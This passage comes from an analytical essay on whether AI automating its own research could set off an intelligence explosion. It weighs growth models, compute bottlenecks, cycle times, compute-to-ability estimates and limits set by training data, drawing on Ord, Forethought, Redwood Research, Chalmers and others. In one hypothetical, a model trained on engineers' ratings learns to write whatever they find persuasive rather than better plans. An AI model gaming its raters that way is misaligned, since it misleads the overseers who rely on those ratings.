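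The same correction applies to the twelvefold gain that users of Anthropic's best internal model reported in October 2026. Even if that model scored only 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, research effort would rise by about 5% per point. But the share of research that AI can do is rising, so a correction based on past salaries will become less accurate.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reaches an answer similar to the corrected one in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, but says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

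Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

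### What an acceleration would show

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI progress had already sped up, as some people think. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and announced Mythos within a few months, but Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it.

Naam argued in September that there was no sign of an acceleration yet. METR had more evidence when it assessed Anthropic in October. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR as saying that progress at the company sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though Smith points out that the assessment used Anthropic's own measure of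 capability.

Even if METR is right, the speed-up doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose q is 3 and g is 2, so the steps take 12, 18 and 27 months. If AI assistants now make the whole lab four times as fast, the same steps take 3, 4.5 and 6.75 months. Progress is faster, but each step still takes 50% longer than the one before. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the steps would have to keep getting shorter while the number of people and chips stayed the same.

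Labs are changing those inputs quickly, which makes such a test hard to run. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher used almost no paid AI work per day in February 2026 and about $600 worth by late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their estimate of r because they did not know what share of total research spending it represented. Including it would make research input grow faster and therefore lower r, unless progress had sped up by as much.

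According to Smith, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI has been improving faster, but that each unit of improvement has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. As with chips, the important question is how much harder each doubling becomes, since r can be above 1 even when costs are rising.

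The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects gains to outpace costs soon. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where persistence can uncover many easy results. This is a reason to expect a large burst of progress, but whether it would continue depends on what remains once AI has found the easy results, which is hard to estimate from its success in mathematics.

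Gains can also compound through money. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. They report that revenue at leading AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, though investors still provide most of the money the labs spend. The revenue loop is slower than the software loop because a company has to wait for its new chips and data centres.

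## Limits set by experiments, computing power and time

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not the experiments they need. To test an idea for a new layer, an agent has to train a network that contains it, and the lab has a limited number of chips. With a budget of 10,000 small training runs, the lab can properly test only about 68 new designs, no matter how many researchers propose ideas.

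Better researchers would help more, because they would choose better designs to test. Suppose four of the 68 designs usually work. If the researchers could tell in advance which designs were good, all 68 might work, and progress would be 17 times as fast. To go faster still, they would need either designs that bring larger gains or ways to test designs with fewer resources.

### What a hundredfold rise in labour yields

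Economists often describe this kind of limit with a CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution):

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here R is research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour (human and AI), and γ is the weight given to computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

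This table keeps computing power fixed, gives both inputs equal weight and starts research effort at 1:

| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | about 3,200 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, careful thought can make up for missing experiments, and a hundred times as much labour produces 35 times as much research. When σ is below 1, research output has a limit that adding researchers cannot raise.

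The ceiling also depends on γ. Salaries seem to make up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests that computing power should have a weight nearer two thirds than a half. With σ at 0.83, a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, progress speeds up when the returns to research, r, are above 1, as in the simpler model. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the returns counts, so r would have to be above 3 if that share is one third. If σ is below 1, progress can keep speeding up only if each gain makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

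### Why the same data point in opposite directions

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep its costs down buys more of it per employee. The more strongly labs respond to this price change, the higher σ is.

The baseline model measures research compute in calculations and estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. An alternative model instead uses the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a lab can afford, because an experiment that was large enough in 2016 may tell researchers little about a model trained in 2024. Its estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra labour is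 useless without extra experiments.

Both results can come from the same history. Suppose that over several years wages triple, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the size of the largest training run and the lab's compute per employee both grow a hundredfold.

Labour has become 30 times as expensive relative to a calculation, and the lab has shifted heavily towards calculations. This implies a σ of about 1.35, so the two inputs look like substitutes. But a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much, while wages have only tripled, and the lab still runs as many experiments per employee as it did at the start. Measured in experiments, σ is 0 and the inputs look like complements.

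Neither estimate is reliable. The data contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, although the alternative model is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. They acknowledge that the alternative model's estimate could be badly wrong.

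The baseline result is not very stable either. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The 0.89 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of experiments to training of one to three, not nine to one, although the two figures may not count the same things. A different ratio would not change either value of σ if it stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

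They also suggest that a lab could measure σ more cheaply by giving different amounts of computing power to teams of AI agents instead of teams of people. The lab could double the size of the AI teams without hiring anyone.

### Smaller, better-chosen and cheaper experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute probably won't stop an acceleration in its early stages. Estimates of σ from other industries imply that unlimited labour would make progress only 2 to 100 times as fast. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible for AI research. It also notes that the estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so they are little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold rise.

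Running smaller experiments is one way around the limit. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their alternative model, but a fixed saving raises the limit only once. To keep raising it, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. It is uncertain how far they could take this, because designs often rank differently in small runs than in large ones.

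Automated researchers could also choose and design experiments better, and stop the unpromising ones early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that estimates based only on the number of workers leave out an important factor, which is how good those workers are.

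The strongest reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ. Computing power then no longer limits research, and the test is again whether r is above 1.

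This works only if experiments on models of a given ability remain useful as the best models improve. If researchers have to test new ideas on models close to the best they can train, greater efficiency improves those models but doesn't let the lab run more experiments.

Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years. The world therefore had enough chips for fewer and fewer full-size experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is reasonable evidence against a strict limit. However, the number of such experiments at a leading lab may not have fallen if its share of the world's chips grew. Some of the measured progress also came from designs such as the transformer, whose advantage increases with scale.

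Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, and it says the exact value makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the value seems to matter earlier under Forethought's own formula, in which a thousandfold rise in labour makes research 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. For a 100,000-fold rise, the figures are 20 and 316.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

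### Other work that needs the same chips

Even a lab that could test every idea cheaply might need more chips to benefit from what it found. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the lab gets more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to behave so simply, but the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows the same tendency. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less restrictive explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets kept growing. A lab with a fixed number of chips might look for different ones.

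The AI researchers themselves also run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that the simplest growth equation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it gets from each chip. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same chips over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything else back:

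largest possible rise in research = (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−s))

Tadepalli sets s, a measure of how easily one research task can replace another, at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research only about 6 times as fast as it would be with people alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

Progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips only if the returns on capability and efficiency are both above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain input at random from its range. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

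By design, the model excludes the compute needed for experiments and training runs. The 49% therefore covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour quickly enough, and a limit on experiments would probably lower that figure.

### Why growth in cycles can't easily reach infinity

A lab with more chips can run more experiments at the same time, but each generation of AI still has to wait for the previous one. The growth equation leaves out this wait because it treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord models improvement in separate cycles instead and asks when growth could still become infinite at a definite date.

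Suppose, as in Solomonoff's example, that each cycle takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the total never exceeds two years. Now suppose that no cycle can take less than an eighth of a year, about six and a half weeks. The two sequences are identical for the first four cycles and then separate. The table also includes a sequence that shrinks more slowly, with cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on:

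| Cycles completed | Years if each cycle takes half as long as the last | Years if cycles take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Years if cycles halve but can't go below 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.93 | 2.63 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 3.88 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 5.19 | 13.88 |

Only the halving sequence fits infinitely many cycles into a finite time. Cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also become arbitrarily short, but their total time grows without limit.

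Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle, or its generation time, and ΔAₙ is the improvement it brings. Even gains that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would be enough, because their sum grows without limit. But if cycle times do not shrink fast enough, even enormous gains per cycle cannot make up for it.

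Ord expects that training time will eventually reach a minimum, so a graph that rises to infinity on a particular date is a poor guide to what would happen near that date.

### Growth can still be faster than exponential

Exponential growth multiplies ability by the same factor in every period. A lab can achieve faster growth than this without shortening its cycles if each cycle multiplies ability by a larger factor than the last.

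Suppose each cycle takes a year and squares the system's ability, which starts at 2. Ability reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at every date. If ability instead grew continuously at the same yearly rate, so that dA/dt = A² − A, it would become infinite after about eight months.

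Real research is less tidy than this, since labs work on several improvements at once and release them at different times. But Ord notes that growth stays finite even in a continuous model, as long as there is a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research.

He thinks the growth could plausibly go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
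2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the first.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each cycle makes a system 50% better. In the first phase, with one cycle a year, ability grows 1.5-fold a year. In the third phase, if cycles shorten to a month, it grows about 130-fold a year.

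These phases depend on each cycle multiplying ability by the same factor. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, the gains per cycle will already be shrinking in the second phase, and the steep exponential may never appear. Ord allows for other patterns. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

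Progress can still be fast when there is a minimum cycle time. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade. Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### Which searches can repeat quickly

Most of the searches that agents have carried out fall between two of Ord's cycle times, seconds for redesigning the scaffold (the software around a fixed model) and months for better pre-training. But the time needed to try a change can be much shorter than the time before that change improves the agent doing the research:

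| What the search changes | Time for one trial or search | What must happen before the agent benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds to make the change, hours to test it on research tasks | Nothing more |
| Settings or layers of a small model | Five minutes in autoresearch, about 17 hours per idea in Safdar and Saadeldin's study | The lab trains a new large model with the change |
| Training data for an existing model | About 60 hours for Claude Sonnet 5's search | The lab trains the existing model further |
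| Pre-training method | Months | The lab finishes the large run |

Scaffold changes have the shortest complete cycle because the agent can use the new version immediately. But testing whether a new scaffold makes an agent a better researcher takes much longer than writing it. In AI4AI-Bench, a single research task could take 16 hours, including the final training run. An agent could test its scaffold on quicker tasks, but it might then improve only at those.

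Ord expects that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold will soon run out of improvements, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an agent good at research. Faster kernels also help without retraining, because they let the lab run more copies of the same agent on its chips, but those gains are limited too.

Small architectures take minutes to hours to test, but the results don't improve the agent itself until the lab uses them to train a new model. An agent that runs a hundred trials a night completes about 18,000 in six months. If the lab trains one large model at the end of that time, the trials may make that model much better, but the agent will have run all 18,000 without becoming more capable.

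Larger tests also take longer. If a run with 34 million parameters takes five minutes on one GPU, a run with a billion takes about three and a half days on the same GPU. The lab can shorten that by using more GPUs, but that leaves fewer for other experiments.

Speeding up only the quick parts of a cycle has a limited effect. Suppose a generation takes six months, two for research and four for the main training run. If AI makes the research a hundred times as fast, the generation still takes just over four months. The lab could then use a more efficient algorithm to shorten the run, but it would forgo the better model that the same algorithm could produce in a full-length run. For example, an algorithm that halves the compute needed for training can deliver an equally good model in two months or a better one in four.

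Agents can tune settings, speed up kernels and adjust scaffolds many times within one model generation. Gains that need a newly pre-trained model have to wait for the next large training run, even when the ideas behind them came from five-minute trials.

New paradigms probably depend on the slow cycles most. For example, thousands of quick trials of reinforcement learning would have kept failing until a stronger pre-trained model was available. If a new paradigm needed five large training runs of four months each, and each run had to be planned from the results of the one before, the runs would take 20 months however fast the agents could think. A lab with five times as many chips could do all five at once in four months, but it would have to plan them all before seeing any results.

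## Whether capability stops at the level of human engineers

A lab that finds more efficient algorithms can use them to run more copies of the same AI system, to run it faster, or to build a smarter one. The growth equation counts all three as labour, so judging whether the quality of the work also rises past the level of human engineers requires separate evidence.

### What ten times more effective compute buys

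Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how an AI company might divide such a gain. It forecasts that in the first year after AI takes over all of a company's research, better algorithms would multiply its effective compute by about a million. It then guesses what each factor of ten would bring:

| | Each factor of ten | A factor of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times as many | about 730 times as many |
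| Speed of each copy | 1.25 times as fast | about 4 times as fast |
| Ability | 1.2 standard deviations higher | about 7 standard deviations higher |

The first two rows multiply and the third adds. The estimate rounds the number of copies up to 1,000 times as many.

The standard deviation here measures how much people in one profession differ in ability. If ability follows a normal distribution in a profession of two million people, the ranks look like this:

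| Standard deviations above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300,000th |
| 2 | about 50,000th |
| 3 | about 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | just above the best person |
| 6 | the best person from 500 Earths |
| 7 | the best person from 400,000 Earths |

Redwood Research guesses that when AI first takes over AI research, each copy will be about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Improving by seven more standard deviations would put it about 11 standard deviations above the median. The human range probably ends between 7 and 9 standard deviations above the median, so there would be no human example of that level.

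The figure of 1.2 comes mainly from two comparisons of language models. In the first, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took American admissions tests and other exams for which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain was 1.2. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so each tenfold increase in effective compute brought a gain of between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations.

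The second comparison covers three OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each successive model scored about one standard deviation above the previous one, both in programming contests and in a maths competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Redwood Research assumes a similar increase from o1-preview to o1.

Two other comparisons give higher figures. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to above the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 for each tenfold increase. However, comparing two moments in a single run can exaggerate the speed of progress, and a larger version of the program needed more compute to reach the same levels. The other comparison uses the weak correlation between brain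 size and IQ in people. It gives 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, but it depends on treating a larger brain as a larger training run.

This evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, since its newest model is o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. Redwood Research calls the estimate more speculative than its usual work and gives the 1.2 "huge error bars". The largest weakness is that the language models all took tests with answer keys, and nearly all their scores were within the human range, while the estimate extends those results to open-ended research at ability levels far above any human's.

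A second method gives a similar answer, 7.5 standard deviations. It assumes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few researchers, a gap of about 3 standard deviations, and that the year after full automation brings five years of progress. But the two-year figure is only illustrative, so the similar result adds little support.

### Logarithmic returns

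The estimate already includes steeply diminishing returns to compute:

ability = starting ability + 1.2 × log₁₀(effective compute ÷ starting effective compute)

Going from 100,000 units of compute to a million adds 1.2 standard deviations, the same as going from 1 unit to 10, but takes 100,000 times as much extra compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

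Some people conclude from such a logarithm that self-improvement must slow to almost nothing, a view that Yudkowsky (2013) describes and rejects in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. They argue that most problems have an exponentially large number of possible solutions, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only log(w). If it reinvests that gain, it gets log(w + log(w)). With w at a million and logarithms to base 10, the first return is 6 and the second is 6.000003, so reinvestment adds almost nothing.

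In this scenario, a company can build machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the total work they do grows only logarithmically with their number, even into the millions, and hiring people remains cheaper.

Greater ability may multiply a researcher's output, whereas the argument assumes it only adds to that output. If each tenfold increase in compute raises ability by 1.2 standard deviations, and each such rise makes researchers ten times as productive, then research grows in proportion to compute, and the logarithmic relation between compute and ability does not weaken the loop. If the same rise makes researchers only 10% more productive, the loop is very weak.

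Two guesses already mentioned give a rough estimate of the real figure. In the survey that Forethought cites, the median answer was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher. If that gap is 3 standard deviations, research speed would about double with each 1.2 standard deviations. If a tenfold rise in effective compute adds that much ability, it would about double research speed, before counting any effect from extra copies and speed. Both guesses are weak, and Redwood Research warns that returns could fall sharply just beyond the best humans, even though they look large within the human range.

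*The Hard Intelligence Hypothesis* argues that if intelligence is hard enough, every resource put into it brings less than proportional returns, and a fast takeoff is impossible by any route. It says that anyone who expects AI systems to set one off by designing their successors should show that improvement rises more than proportionally with intelligence over some meaningful range.

Anyone who predicts growth faster than exponential should show that the percentage gain in ability will rise with each generation, but a falling percentage gain would not imply a ceiling. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100, and each generation adds the square root of its current ability. The first generation adds 10%, and the percentage gain falls with each later generation. After 100 generations, ability is about 35 times its starting value and continues to rise.

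### The same progress on different scales

Square roots and logarithms mean little until someone says what one unit of ability is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord illustrates this with Elo, the rating system for chess and Go. Elo is a logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other:

odds of winning = 10^(difference in Elo ÷ 400)

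Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never changes, and gains 100 Elo points a year. Leaving draws aside:

| Years | Lead in Elo | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of winning. Measured by the probability of winning, it is nearly complete after four years. Ord mentions papers that describe chess AI as improving only linearly, though the same improvement could equally be called exponential.

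The problem affects Redwood Research's estimate too. One version of the estimate measures ability in standard deviations, and an alternative measures it by rank, with each tenfold increase in compute making a system's rank 20 times better. The two versions agree fairly well within the human range but diverge beyond it. After a millionfold increase in compute, the rank version puts AI researchers at the level of the best person from ten million Earths. The standard-deviation version puts them at the level of the best person from more than 10²⁰ Earths, if human variation had no limit.

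Redwood Research prefers standard deviations to the rank scale, and uses Go to explain why. The best Go program that a company could build now might have a thousand times the effective compute of the first one to beat the best human, or considerably more. On the rank scale, a thousandfold increase would make it as good as the best player from about 8,000 Earths, but Redwood Research expects it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

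Anyone who claims that returns are diminishing therefore needs to say which measure they are using. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, acknowledges that the argument for an intelligence explosion has the same weakness. He writes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He limits his claims to scales that roughly match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

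The choice of scale matters less for whether AI stops at the level of human engineers. If its ability stops improving, a graph of it goes flat on every scale. But a flat graph doesn't always mean that ability has stopped improving, because test scores level off near 100% even if the system is still getting better. Some measures can also overstate ability. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can usually complete, could go to infinity without the system becoming as intelligent as a person. The system would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or need far more data than people do to learn something new.

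### Rising costs do not single out human level

Suppose each further standard deviation of ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last. A lab whose effective compute grows tenfold every year then gains one standard deviation a year. If its effective compute grows tenfold only every three years, it gains one standard deviation every three years. In both cases, the rate of gain stays the same when the system reaches the level of a human engineer. As in the step model, rising compute requirements slow progress but don't stop it.

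Progress can reach a ceiling if the gains shrink quickly enough, as in the earlier series of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Chalmers bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if gains shrink in this way, if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

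But the ceiling in that example is always about 1.21 times the starting point. A system that starts at half of human level stops at about 0.6 of it, and one that starts at 1.5 times human level stops at about 1.8 times. A lab that runs out of money also stops at a level that depends on its budget. Either limit could be near the level of a human engineer, but only by coincidence.

Chalmers finds it possible but not very plausible that AI would stop at the human level. Either human intelligence would have to be at or near a limit, or people's ability to create intelligence would have to run out exactly when they had matched their own. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have not overcome the case for scepticism, because their arguments depend on growth assumptions with too little support. This is a serious objection to predictions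 that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but it gives no reason for AI to stop at any particular level.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody knows of a reason why building intelligence should suddenly become much harder just past the human level. He thinks there is plenty of room above that level, because most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and humans play chess with visual systems that evolved for other purposes.

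He uses human evolution as evidence of how difficult further gains in intelligence are. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain were ten times harder than the last. He also expects intelligent designers to do much better than natural selection because it cannot plan ahead.

He admits that this record is hard to quantify. Selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger, which could hide rising difficulty. What is hard for evolution may also not be hard for engineers, and people can observe only a planet where intelligence did evolve. The fossil record is therefore weak evidence about the cost of improving AI, but his point that nothing is known to make the human level special does not depend on it.

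Another, simpler reason to doubt that AI will stop at the level of a *competent* engineer is that some people already do much better work. Anyone who expects AI to stop there has to explain what would prevent it from matching those people.

Ord lists several things that might stop an intelligence explosion, including the physical limits of computing, the best that silicon chips or neural networks could do, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the system that began the process. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds that intelligence might become rapidly harder to increase beyond the human level, because there are more facts to keep in mind and subtler connections between them. It compares this to rocketry, where reaching orbit from a moderately larger planet would be nearly impossible. The essay presents this only as conceivable, and nobody has shown that such a threshold exists or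 where it would be. Of these limits, training data is the most clearly connected to human ability.

### Can a model outgrow the text it learned from?

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (FOOM is slang for a sudden leap in AI ability) argues that a language model with enormous capacity, trained on enormous amounts of human text, would imitate human writing extremely well. It could not learn to imitate anyone more intelligent than humans, because its training data contains no such writing. The essay predicts that attempts to get past this limit will be slow and scale badly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* also argues that training on human writing is unlikely to take models past human ability.

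Next-word prediction does set a limit of this kind, because it trains a model to reproduce people's mistakes too. But people can get better answers from such a model without changing it. If it answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the most common of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. This works only when the right answer is the model's most common answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the most common of 101 answers will be right only about 2% of the time.

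A model can do better than the typical person whose writing it was trained on, and it can combine knowledge that no single person has. But imitation alone helps little where most experts are wrong or nobody has found the answer.

Chalmers distinguishes methods that people can extend to produce more intelligent systems from those they cannot. Simulating a human brain and imitating text are both hard to extend, because a more exact simulation or imitation does not make the system more intelligent. He expects machine learning in general to be extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

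Companies have already extended models' capability by training them on problems with checkable answers. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which appeared when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, allowed for a similar method, in which a model uses extra computation to improve its answers and those answers then train another model. The essay also said that AI beginning to develop new network architectures would be a sign of a large increase in the thinking that goes into AI research. Agents now develop new architectures, although their gains have been modest.

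AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and its skill passed the top of the human range without levelling off. The first version of AlphaGo is a closer parallel to a language model, because it began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. It also beat the best players, although Redwood Research guesses that it moved through the human range more slowly than AlphaGo Zero.

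Mathematics is a stronger test because it has no single opponent to beat and far more ways to proceed. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can learn from a correct proof even if no person has written one like it. With AlphaEvolve, Gemini models found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best-known earlier method, from 1969. A system that only repeated its training text could not have found this method.

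The sudden improvement in mathematics that Patel described is also evidence that models trained on human text can exceed the level of that text. It is weaker evidence that they reason better than the best mathematicians, because a system can be more persistent than any person without having better ideas.

### When the score depends on human judgement

Go games, formal proofs and training code can all be checked quickly and reliably. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of a training program, for example, is easy to confirm by timing the program. It is much harder to judge whether a research question is worth two years of work.

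Ord points out that much recent progress has relied on rewards that a program can verify, and that performance may plateau on tasks without such rewards. In that case, even unlimited effective compute might not make a system better than people at everything.

Training on human ratings could stop capability near human level. Suppose a company trains a model to write research plans by asking engineers which of two plans is better. While the plans are mediocre, the engineers choose correctly 90% of the time, and the model learns from their choices. As the plans approach the limit of what they can judge, the engineers' accuracy falls towards 50%, at which point their choices carry no information about which plan is better. Further training could make the plans worse if the model learns to write whatever the engineers find persuasive.

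The limit in this example is the engineers' ability to judge work, which can be well above their ability to produce it. Many people can follow a clever proof or recognise a good design that they could never have come up with themselves. Training on human ratings could therefore take a model past the level of human engineers, though the ratings would probably stop helping at some point.

Results in AI research are harder to judge than results in Go, but easier than those of tasks that only people can judge. A research direction eventually produces a model that anyone can test, but this takes a long time. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself in three days. If testing one research direction takes a four-month training run, a system learns the results of only three directions a year, and each result also depends on many decisions other than the one being tested. Smaller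 experiments provide more feedback, but the design that does best in them may not be the best at full scale.

A system trained this way could become far better than engineers at tuning kernels but remain worse at choosing what to study. The results so far fit this pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering on two open-ended research questions, but the reviewers clearly rejected the papers it wrote. Those papers are too few to show where its judgement will stop improving.

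Much depends on whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. To address this, Chalmers distinguishes two capacities, G and H. G improves itself, as programming ability might if better programmers build better programmers. H is whatever capacity people care about, such as scientific judgement. If the two are correlated, growth in G will bring growth in H. He says that such correlations are far from obvious, and that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

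If programming and choosing a research direction require mostly different skills, even very fast progress on checkable tasks would leave a system's research judgement near the level of the people who trained it.

### Chollet and Chiang on self-improvement

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, doubts that AI systems can keep designing more intelligent successors. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he argues that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He takes this as overwhelming evidence that a single brain cannot do it.

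This evidence is weaker than the number of people makes it seem, because very few of them ever tried and almost none had computers. No one has designed and built a modern chip alone either, but large teams with the right tools do so routinely. Chollet's observation is a good reason to doubt that one isolated system could quickly redesign itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that thousands of cooperating systems could.

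Game-playing programs do not refute Chollet. Their designers built something better than themselves at Go, but Ord notes that Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn many different skills efficiently. A program that needs millions of games to learn one skill has little intelligence by that definition, even if it plays very well.

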